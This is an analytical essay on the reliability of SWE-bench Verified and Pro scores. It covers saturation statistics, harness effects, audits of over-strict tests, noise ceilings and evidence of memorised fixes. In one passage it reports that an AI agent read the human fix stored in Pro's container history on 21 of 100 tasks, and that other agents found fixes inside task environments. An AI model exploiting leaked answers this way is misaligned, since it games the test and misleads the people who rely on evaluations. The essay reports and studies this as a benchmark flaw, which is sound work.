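On SWE-bench both terms are 100%, so *H* is zero. Extra tests and harder tasks can lower the agents' scores, leaving more room below the reference, while partial credit raises the scores and spreads out the weaker agents. All three leave *H* at zero as long as the reference must still pass in full. An agent can score above the human fix only on a criterion where that fix can score below the maximum.

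Some criteria already meet this condition. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. Human fixes can also change more code than necessary, and a program's speed has no fixed maximum. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests going beyond human solutions by using unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check.

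Even when the condition is met, an agent that beats the reference may only have been lucky, because a reference can also lose points when the judging is inconsistent. METR included the human patches partly to allow for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

A benchmark with no maximum score can also gain one when people convert its results to pass or fail. The benchmark AlgoTune measures how much an agent speeds up numerical programs, so its scores have no fixed maximum. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune* dataset converts each result to 1 if the speedup is at least 1.0 and to 0 otherwise. A program that runs twice as fast as the original then gets the same score as one that runs fifty times as fast.

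## How saturation shows in the scores

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents' scores are so close together near the top that the benchmark can no longer separate better agents from worse ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a benchmark as saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level that seems attainable in practice. If the top models are indistinguishable but could still score much higher, the benchmark has only stagnated.

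A high score alone does not show that a benchmark is saturated. Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of Verified and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6%, a gap too large to be chance, so its scores still separated the two models. Saturation is evidence that agents have mastered a skill only if the tasks cover the skill well and the tests grade it correctly. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on Verified but 79.2% on Pro, so its near-perfect score on the small bug fixes in Verified did not carry over to the larger changes in Pro.

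### Scores on Verified and Pro

Verified uses a different selection of tasks from the original SWE-bench, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the 1.96% that the best model got on the original in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the record on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, a gain of about 30 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had set the 80.9% record in November 2025, so the record did not rise in the last three of those months. OpenAI blamed faulty tests and memorised fixes, stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro instead.

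The plateau at 81% turned out not to be the ceiling. In April 2026 Mythos Preview solved about 65 more tasks than Opus 4.5 had. The table gives Anthropic's results on both benchmarks, since Anthropic's models held the records throughout this period:

| Model | Date | Verified | Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 93.9% | 77.8% |
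| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 96.0% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | – | 89.9% |

R&D World (2026) took the figures for the two Mythos models from Anthropic's documents, and GMagazine reported the figures for Opus 5. Anthropic kept publishing Verified results after OpenAI stopped, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 has a section on SWE-bench.

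The 89.9% for Opus 5.5 is less certain. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, copied it from llm-stats, a website that collects the scores developers report for their own models. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) names Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode and CursorBench as the coding tests on which the model did well, but does not mention SWE-bench. If the figure is right, SWE-bench Pro had not saturated by September 2026, because the next model on the same list, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was more than eight points behind.

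The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, as OpenAI noted when it stopped recommending the benchmark. Some of that rise probably reflects looser limits on the agents. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when the benchmark came out, but Scale AI's leaderboard now lists the same model at 41.8% with high reasoning effort. Most runs on that leaderboard have no cost cap and may take up to 250 turns.

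The best score on Pro depends on who ran the test and on which tasks. In autumn 2026 it was 89.9% in the developers' own reports. On Scale AI's leaderboards, it was 61.5% for the public tasks and 51.5% for the 276 tasks from startups' private code. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the top score on both leaderboards. The harness explains only part of the difference between the developers' scores and Scale AI's, because Scale AI had not listed the strongest Anthropic models.

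Below the leaders, Morph's September list of Verified scores has ten models from eight developers between 80.0% and 80.9%. The highest and lowest of these models differ by at most five tasks, so their order is meaningless.

### How large a gap has to be

A score on 500 tasks is an estimate of how an agent would do on a much larger supply of similar tasks. With another 500, the score would come out slightly different. For a score *s* on *N* tasks, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error,

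$$\mathrm{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. On Verified, that is about 3.5 points at a score of 80% and 2.1 points at 94%. The uncertainty shrinks near the top, so a gap of a given size becomes easier to detect. But the room for a gap shrinks faster:

| Score on 500 tasks | Standard error | Distance to 100%, in standard errors |
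|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8 points | 11.2 |
| 94% | 1.1 points | 5.6 |
| 99% | 0.4 points | 2.2 |

To compare two agents, the simplest method treats their scores as independent and combines the two standard errors:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(s_1)^2 + \mathrm{SE}(s_2)^2}.$$

ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* compared Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% with 77.9% for GPT-5.1 Codex Max and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The standard error of each difference is about 2.6 points, so Opus 4.5 leads Codex Max by 1.2 standard errors and Gemini by 1.8, both below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. By the same method, Opus 5 at 96.0% and Mythos Preview at 93.9% are 1.5 standard errors apart, which is also below the threshold.

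Comparing confidence intervals by eye is even less sensitive. Scale AI gives two models the same rank if their intervals overlap. By that rule the older Muse Spark, at 55.0%, would share first place with Muse Spark 1.1, at 61.5%, because the older model's interval ends at 58.6% and the newer model's starts at 58.4%. Yet the 6.5-point difference is 2.7 standard errors, fairly strong evidence that the newer model is better.

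### Only disagreements count

All of these calculations ignore the fact that both agents attempt the same tasks. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only agent A solves and *c* the number that only agent B solves. Tasks that both solve add equally to the two scores, and tasks that neither solves add nothing, so the gap is

$$s_A - s_B = \frac{b - c}{N}.$$

Tasks on which every agent gets the same result cannot affect the ranking. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) reports scores from 64.0% to 89.4% for 18 models run on Verified in a single harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI. All 18 models solved at least 114 of the tasks. The true number is probably a good deal higher, because the count includes only tasks where the edits from all 18 runs could be replayed exactly, and about 3% of runs failed that check. There were at most 18 tasks that no model solved.

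When two agents both score high, only a small share of the tasks can help show which is better. If agent A scores 95% on a 500-task benchmark and agent B scores 93%, A fails 25 tasks and B fails 35. Their results can differ on at most 60 tasks, so at least 440 don't help rank them.

The unpaired method gives a standard error of 1.5 points for this 2-point gap, and agents of equal ability would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. That is inconclusive. A paired test looks only at the disagreements and asks how often a fair coin would split them so unevenly. The answer depends on how many there are:

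| Only A solves | Only B solves | Chance of so uneven a split between equal agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 4% |
| 20 | 10 | 10% |
| 35 | 25 | 25% |

The scores are 95% and 93% in every row. A's lead is just statistically significant at the usual 5% level with a 15–5 split, but not with a 20–10 split. Readers cannot tell which row applies from the two percentages alone, so comparisons would be much more useful if developers published the result for every task.

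Even with a paired test, once an agent reaches 99% on Verified, no rival can beat it by a statistically significant margin in a single run. If B fails only five tasks and A solves all 500, the split is 5–0, which would happen 6% of the time between equal agents. A paired test can also mislead when applied to many pairs. Ten equally good models make 45 pairs, and at a 5% threshold about two of those would appear to differ by luck.

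### Variation between runs

Scores also depend on luck because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists results on another benchmark built from repository issues. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 52.9% (standard error 1.06 points) and GPT-5.2 averaged 51.7% (standard error 1.21 points). The gap between them is smaller than its own standard error. Opus 4.6 solved 70.8% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, so it solved many tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

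The published standard errors leave out a larger source of uncertainty, the choice of tasks. The percentages are consistent with 48 tasks run five times each. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks alone would give a standard error of about 7 points, so the published figures must cover only the variation between runs on these tasks. More runs would reduce the error from that variation, but reducing the error from task choice requires more tasks.

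### Harness, reasoning effort and infrastructure

A change of harness or settings can move a model's score by more than the gap between the top models. Here are some measured cases:

| Model and benchmark | What differs | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex, Pro | Developer's harness or Scale AI's | 56.4% and 41.0% | 15.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pro | Two harnesses | 50.5% and 43.0% | 7.5 points |
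| Claude Opus 4.5, Pro | The same two harnesses | 51.6% and 50.2% | 1.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Verified | Developer's report or Copilot CLI | 85.2% and 80.6% | 4.6 points |

The Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 figures come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*. Opus leads Sonnet by 1.1 points in one harness and by 7.2 in the other. Running every model in the same harness makes a comparison fairer but not neutral, because some models' scores drop much more than others' in an unfamiliar harness.

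Other harness comparisons are too small to be conclusive. Morph reports that a team at imec, a Belgian research institute, ran 64 Pro tasks in three harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 tasks in Claude Code, 31 in Codex and 28 in Pi. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is nearly 8 percentage points, but it could easily be chance. Costs differed more clearly. With another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved one more task than Claude Code for about half the computing cost.

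Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, has effects of a similar size. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports Anthropic's figures for Verified, on which Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5 at medium effort and beat it by 4.3 points at high effort. That gain is larger than Opus 4.5's 3-point lead over GPT-5.1 Codex Max. More effort does not always help. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 command-line tasks, Opus 5 scored 44.4% at its second-highest setting and 43.3% at its highest, though a difference of less than one task is probably noise.

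Changes to a harness can also distort a record of progress. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for Verified, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Its main graph now shows only results from after the upgrade. That is the right choice, because mixing old and new results would make better software around the models look like progress in the models themselves.

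Some infrastructure faults lower scores unnoticed. A developer reported in July 2026 that one way of running Pro's grader stopped waiting for a test suite after 60 seconds and marked the task as unsolved, with no visible error. Slow suites are common in Pro's Go and JavaScript projects, so this fault would lower an agent's score because of the task's language. CAIS also fixed problems in its evaluation framework after its first large runs on Pro, and it publishes its hardware setup because the setup can affect results.

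Other faults raise scores. Pro's containers stored history that included the human fix, and whether an agent found it depended partly on the harness. The original SWE-agent hid the history folder from the agent's file listings, but mini-SWE-agent did not. In a March 2026 test with mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the history on 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the report within a week. The top three entries on Scale AI's public leaderboard used mini-SWE-agent, but Scale AI has not said whether those runs came before or after the repair.

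### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition into an index. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divide it by the standard error of the difference to get *R*, and calculate

$$S = e^{-R^2}.$$

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. The researchers call saturation high at 0.7 or more, a level that 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached. The share with high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant.

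Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, but this is weak evidence, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, partly because more tasks mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same.

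The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of tasks *N* with $N^{\alpha}$ to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. They set α to 0.5, so Verified's 500 tasks count as about 22. When the actual number of tasks was used instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the index's five categories, but their order barely changed.

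Verified's saturation index varies widely with these choices. The benchmark's five best reported scores by July 2026 were 96.0%, 95.5%, 95.0%, 93.9% and 88.6%. The standard formula gives an index of 0.42, which counts as moderate saturation. With all 500 tasks the index is almost zero, because Opus 4.8 in fifth place is clearly worse than Opus 5. Comparing only the top four with the standard formula gives 0.90, which counts as very high saturation. The top four models are hard to separate and the fifth is behind them, so whether Verified counts as saturated depends on which agents someone wants to compare.

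The index also cannot distinguish stagnation from saturation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Ten models scored between 80.0% and 80.9% on Verified, and the index for the best five of them would be above 0.99. Anyone who had looked only at those five would have concluded that Verified was saturated, even though another model could solve 65 more tasks.

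## Over-strict tests, memorised fixes and scores above the noise ceiling

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that 82 of Verified's 500 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. An agent that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 83.6%, which is the benchmark's noise ceiling. In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Claude Mythos 5 had also already scored 80.3% on Pro, where OpenAI's audit implies a noise ceiling of about 70%. Either agents pass many tasks they should not be able to pass, or the audits counted too many tasks as broken.

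### How a test rejects a correct patch

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors, includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes that show what kind of value a variable holds. The user wants an argument written as `a: str = None` to appear in the diagram as `a : String`.

The developer who fixed this issue wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. If an agent's patch reads the type hints correctly but calls the function something else, Python cannot load the test file, and every test in it fails.

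The task sympy-18199 has a different fault. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. A user noticed that it missed the root 0 in cases such as `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The pull request fixed this, resolved two other issues and made the function work when *p* is not prime. The task description contains only the missing-root issue, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

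OpenAI called the tests in the pylint task "narrow" and those in the SymPy task "wide". It later renamed the two faults "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". Either loosening the tests or telling the agent what they require can repair a task with an underspecified prompt.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

To choose tasks for the February audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and took the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks were seriously flawed:

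| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the human fix that the issue does not mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. A strong model had kept failing these tasks, so broken ones are bound to be common among them. If the other 362 tasks in Verified are all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is broken. OpenAI did not audit them, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

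The developers who screened Verified in 2024 probably missed these faults because over-strict tests are hard to notice from the human fix alone. The reviewer has to imagine a different fix that is also correct. By 2026 OpenAI had many failed attempts by strong models, and these included correct fixes that differed from the human one.

### OpenAI's audit of Pro

OpenAI audited Pro five months after recommending it. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

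In one review, AI agents with access to each repository examined every task several times, running the tests, reading the surrounding code and studying how models had failed. A researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference patch before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

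Neither review could find faults that the filter had missed, and any such faults would make the counts too low. But the engineers saw only tasks already under suspicion, which may have made them more willing to call a task broken. Datacurve's smaller audit of Pro also found many wrong rejections.

### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

Expert review is slow and expensive to repeat for each new benchmark. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) replaced the experts with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The study's model calls cost $138 in total.

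Each model reads the task description and the tests, but not the repository or the reference patch. It scores the tests on whether they would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write if they knew the repository and had read the description. A score of 1 or 2 means they would. A 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid results, such as one exact error message. A 4 means they depend on how the developer wrote the fix, as in pylint-4551. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task as over-strict only if both models give it a 3 or a 4.

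To measure the accuracy of these flags, Aggarwal and Hu needed tasks whose tests were already known to be over-strict or sound. Some of the over-strict examples were original SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified because all three reviewers thought the tests might reject valid fixes. The other 75 were Pro tasks that *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a 2026 project, had revised because their tests were too narrow. That project had collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revised 102 in total. The sound examples were Verified tasks that all three reviewers had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 public submissions had solved with differing patches.

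On the 206 tasks set aside for the final check, the two models caught 100 of the 112 over-strict tasks (89%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 94 sound ones (4%). They caught 97% of the over-strict tasks left out of Verified but only 78% of those from Pro. These were all fairly clear cases, so the accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks they knew to be sound, so the false-alarm rate on Pro is also unknown.

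Across the full benchmarks, the models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* repaired far fewer Pro tasks (102), but it started from faults that people had already reported.

The top 30 Verified submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Difficulty does not explain the whole gap. The models flagged difficult tasks more often, perhaps because their tests are stricter (58% of tasks that take over an hour, compared with 13% of those under 15 minutes). But within each of these groups, agents solved the flagged tasks over 50 percentage points less often than the others.

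### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu tested more directly whether the failed patches were correct, since a low solve rate does not show this. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests of flagged tasks to remove only the requirements that the task description doesn't specify. A rewritten set counted as valid if the unrepaired code still failed it and the reference patch and the previously passing patches still passed. Aggarwal and Hu then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the fail-to-pass tests but had broken nothing else. With the looser tests, 1,331 (61%) passed.

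In pylint-4661, for example, the issue is a request for Pylint to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and to follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The original tests require a different folder, the one for cached files, so an agent that followed the issue would have failed. None of the 30 submissions passed the original tests, but all 30 passed the looser ones.

Looser tests let more patches through even if the original tests were fine. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither model had flagged and had Claude loosen one requirement anyway. Of 417 failed patches on those tasks, 29% then passed. Most of the passing patches came from five tasks, and in four of those, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the failed patches passed.

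The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct patches. If loosening had the same side effect on flagged tasks as on the control tasks, roughly half of the newly passing patches would pass only because the tests were weaker. That estimate is probably too high, because much of the 29% came from five tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged the tasks and rewrote the tests, so the rewriting is not an independent check on the flagging.

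Over-strict tests lower some submissions' scores more than others. Counting every newly passing patch as a success would add 33 to 60 tasks to each of the 30 submissions and change the rank of 28 of them. One submission using GPT-5.2 would gain 60 tasks and rise from joint 23rd to joint 14th, while the two joint leaders would gain 41 and 38 tasks and fall to third and fourth.

### METR's lower figure

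In METR's study, maintainers from three of the Verified projects reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). METR cited this result to support its assumption that maintainers would also reject patches that fail the tests.

Much of the difference comes from how the samples were chosen. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed, so broken tasks were overrepresented. METR's patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR notes that it did not choose them at random. METR's sample is also so small that a 95% confidence interval around 1 in 27 extends up to about 19%.

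METR's maintainers also applied a stricter standard, accepting a patch only if they were willing to merge it. A patch can do everything the issue asks and still fall short on style. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, and agents' merge rates were between a third and a half of their test pass rates.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the findings are. Aggarwal and Hu's 30 submissions failed 3,838 times in total, and 1,331 of the failed patches (35%) passed the looser tests. If 35% of METR's 27 issues also had a correct patch, and maintainers would merge a third to a half of these, they would have found three to five valid patches. They found one, which is low but could be chance. Some of METR's agents, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also fairly weak, so their failed patches were probably more often wrong.

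METR's figure is therefore poor evidence that over-strict tests are rare, but it suggests that the patches these tests reject are often not ready to merge anyway.

### How many broken tasks agents must have passed

Suppose that *K* of a benchmark's *N* tasks are broken. The noise ceiling is

$$c = \frac{N-K}{N}.$$

An agent with a score of *s* passes *Ns* tasks. At most *N* − *K* of those can be sound, so the number of broken tasks it passes, *B*, is at least

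$$B \ge Ns - (N-K) = N(s-c).$$

For Mythos Preview on Verified, this comes to 500 × (0.939 − 0.836) = 51.5. Even if the model solved all 418 sound tasks, it must have passed at least about 52 of the 82 that OpenAI considers broken. If it failed 2% of the sound tasks, it must have passed about 60 broken ones.

The table repeats the calculation for other scores and other counts of broken tasks:

| Benchmark and source of the count | Broken tasks | Noise ceiling | Model and score | Fewest broken tasks passed |
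|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, OpenAI | 82 | 83.6% | Mythos Preview, 93.9% | 52 (63%) |
| Verified, OpenAI | 82 | 83.6% | Claude Opus 5, 96.0% | 62 (76%) |
| Verified, Aggarwal and Hu | 117 | 76.6% | Mythos Preview, 93.9% | 87 (74%) |
| Pro, OpenAI's agent review | 200 | 72.6% | Mythos 5, 80.3% | 56 (28%) |
| Pro, OpenAI's engineers | 249 | 65.9% | Mythos 5, 80.3% | 105 (42%) |
| Pro, Aggarwal and Hu | 258 | 64.7% | Mythos 5, 80.3% | 114 (44%) |

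Anthropic reported all of these scores itself, but its testing methods cannot fully explain them. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), the independent tester vals.ai measured Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on Verified, so it passed at least 57 of the 82.

Outsiders can only work out the minimum number of broken tasks a model must have passed, because OpenAI has not said which tasks are broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of both audits but not the labels for individual tasks. With those labels, anyone who had a model's results for each task could count how many broken tasks it passed.

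### Broken tasks that are easy to pass

OpenAI's count of broken tasks in Pro includes some whose tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. These tasks raise scores, so they do not belong in a calculation that assumes an agent will fail every broken task.

The agent review put 4.1% of Pro (about 30 tasks) in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% (about 69 tasks) there. If those tasks have no other fault, excluding them from the broken tasks leaves 170 by the agents' count and 180 by the engineers', so the two reviews nearly agree. The noise ceiling rises to 76.7% by the agents' count or 75.4% by the engineers'. To score 80.3%, Mythos 5 must then have passed at least 26 or 36 of the remaining broken tasks, instead of 56 or 105 of the original ones.

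Some of the engineers' 69 tasks probably have other faults, because the engineers often gave a task more than one label. But tests that check too little still seem to account for about half of the excess on Pro, perhaps more.

They do not help with Verified. OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because o3 kept failing them, and a test that checks too little would rarely make a model fail. At least 75 of the 82 broken tasks have tests that require something not stated in the issue.

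### Guessing the unstated details

A broken task may still be solvable. OpenAI sampled tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them in many of its 64 runs. Aggarwal and Hu instructed the models to flag a task if any reasonable correct fix would fail, even if most developers would write one that passes. This is a sensible way to look for faulty tests, but it predicts agents' scores poorly.

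In each of their four false alarms, the tests require a detail that the task description leaves open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message. Nearly all the top submissions still pass these tests, because agents tend to make the same choice as the original developer.

An agent can often work out such a choice from the code around it. OpenAI accepts that some models might think of creating `get_annotation`. The test file imports it alongside `get_visibility`, so the name at least fits a pattern. In sympy-18199, a thorough agent might notice and fix the function's other shortcomings, and so pass tests that the description gives no reason to expect.

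If agents pass a share *g* of the broken tasks by guessing well, the score of an agent that solves every sound task is no longer *c* but

$$c_g = 1 - (1-g)\,\frac{K}{N}.$$

The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the tasks Aggarwal and Hu flagged, which gives a rough value for *g*. On Pro, with OpenAI's lower count of 200 broken tasks, the ceiling becomes 81.1%, slightly above Mythos 5's score of 80.3%. With the engineers' count of 249, it becomes 76.5%. Guessing and tests that check too little could therefore explain Mythos 5's score without any memorised fixes. The less certain 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 would be harder to explain this way, because the model would have had to pass at least 63% of the 200 broken tasks.

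On Verified, the same 31% gives a ceiling of 88.7%. To explain Mythos Preview's score, the rate would have to be at least 63%, twice as high, and to explain Opus 5's it would have to be 76%. Both models are much stronger than the agents behind the 31%, and stronger models are presumably better at inferring what a project's developers would do, but nobody has measured how much better. The 31% may also include some fixes that those agents remembered rather than inferred.

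### Evidence of memorised fixes

SWE-bench tasks come from popular public projects, and developers train models on public code. A model that has seen the reference patch can supply a function name that it could not have worked out from the task description. Contamination therefore helps most on tasks with over-strict tests.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and included it in its solution.

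This is the best evidence that memorisation can let a model pass an over-strict test, because the recall appears in the model's reasoning. But GPT-5.2 seems to have recalled Django's release notes rather than the benchmark. Even if a developer removed every copy of SWE-bench from the training data, the model would still have learned what later versions of Django contain.

OpenAI then looked for memorised tasks more systematically. For each Verified task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the reference patch and the tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns each to draw out details. A judge model rated how much each tested model revealed, and a second judge checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three tested models could reproduce the reference patch or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

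OpenAI published one example for each model, and they are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the number of a Django task. It described the bug, which let usernames end in a line break, and produced the correct change to both of the affected lines.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence saying that Django should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password.
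- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the reference patch *deletes* those lines. They were in the repository before the fix, where any agent working on the task could read them.

The Astropy example shows only that the model knew the old code, although its question showed that it could identify which part the fix had changed. None of the three examples is known to be a broken task, and OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised. The exercise proves that contamination exists but does not measure how many points contamination adds. On Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch word for word.

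Some agents found the fix inside the task environment, so they did not need to remember it. The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Disguising the repository

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much familiarity with the tasks helps a model. They first had people reveal each Verified task gradually to a model that couldn't see the code, and record any specific details it produced before being told them. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual patch or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure probably overstates memorisation, because it includes naming the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well can often infer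 from the issue.

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories. They reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. The bug and the grading stayed the same.

| Model | Original repository | Disguised repository | Drop |
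|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so they are not comparable with those for the other three models. For those three, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue had little or no effect.

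Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise's strange names would make any repository harder to understand. They ran GPT-5.4 mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the model's release, and it solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder in themselves.

This control is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.4 mini lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. Chen and colleagues also ran the control on only one model.

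The experiment measures familiarity with the project as well as memorised fixes. In one Django task, the agent submitted the same patch in both repositories, but it needed 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised one. Knowing Django's layout helped it find the bug quickly. A human developer who has worked on Django for years has the same legitimate advantage. The 6 to 14 points are best read as the value of knowing the project, and an unknown part of that value comes from remembering the fix.

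### Anthropic's memorisation screens

Anthropic accepts that its models have memorised some of the tasks, but argues that this does not explain their progress. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the reference patch and estimate the probability that it came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic also checked separately for comments copied word for word. If either method flagged any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic counted the task as possibly memorised.

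Anthropic then recalculated the scores without those tasks, at many levels of strictness. With all tasks included, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified and 24.4 on Pro. At Anthropic's reference setting, which removes 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark, the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points.

That is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a much better coding model than Opus 4.6. Gains on other tests support this, with scores rising from 27.1% to 59.0% on SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include images, and from 65.4% to 82% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. OpenAI went too far when it said, shortly before Mythos Preview came out, that progress on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvement.

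The screen does not explain how the model got past the noise ceiling, because one model's lead over another is little evidence of whether either score is too high. The system card contains some evidence that memory helped. When Anthropic put the suspicious tasks back in, the older models' scores fell but Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. In one case the model worked out and tested its own solution, then submitted a patch with exactly the same helper functions as the reference. The tests in pylint-4551 require this kind of exact match in helper functions.

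How much memory explains depends on how many of the suspicious tasks are also among OpenAI's broken ones, which neither company has published. The screen removed at most about 75 tasks from Verified. If all 75 were broken, only 7 broken tasks would remain among the other 425, and the noise ceiling for those would be 98%. A score of about 94% would then be below the ceiling, and memory could account for the whole excess. If the removed tasks were no more likely to be broken than the rest, about 70 broken tasks would remain, Mythos Preview would still have passed at least 44 of them, and memory would explain much less of the excess.

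Even that overlap would not be conclusive. A patch must contain the unstated detail to pass an over-strict test, so it will resemble the reference patch whether the model remembered the detail or guessed it. Checking for resemblance therefore cannot reliably distinguish memorisation from a guess.

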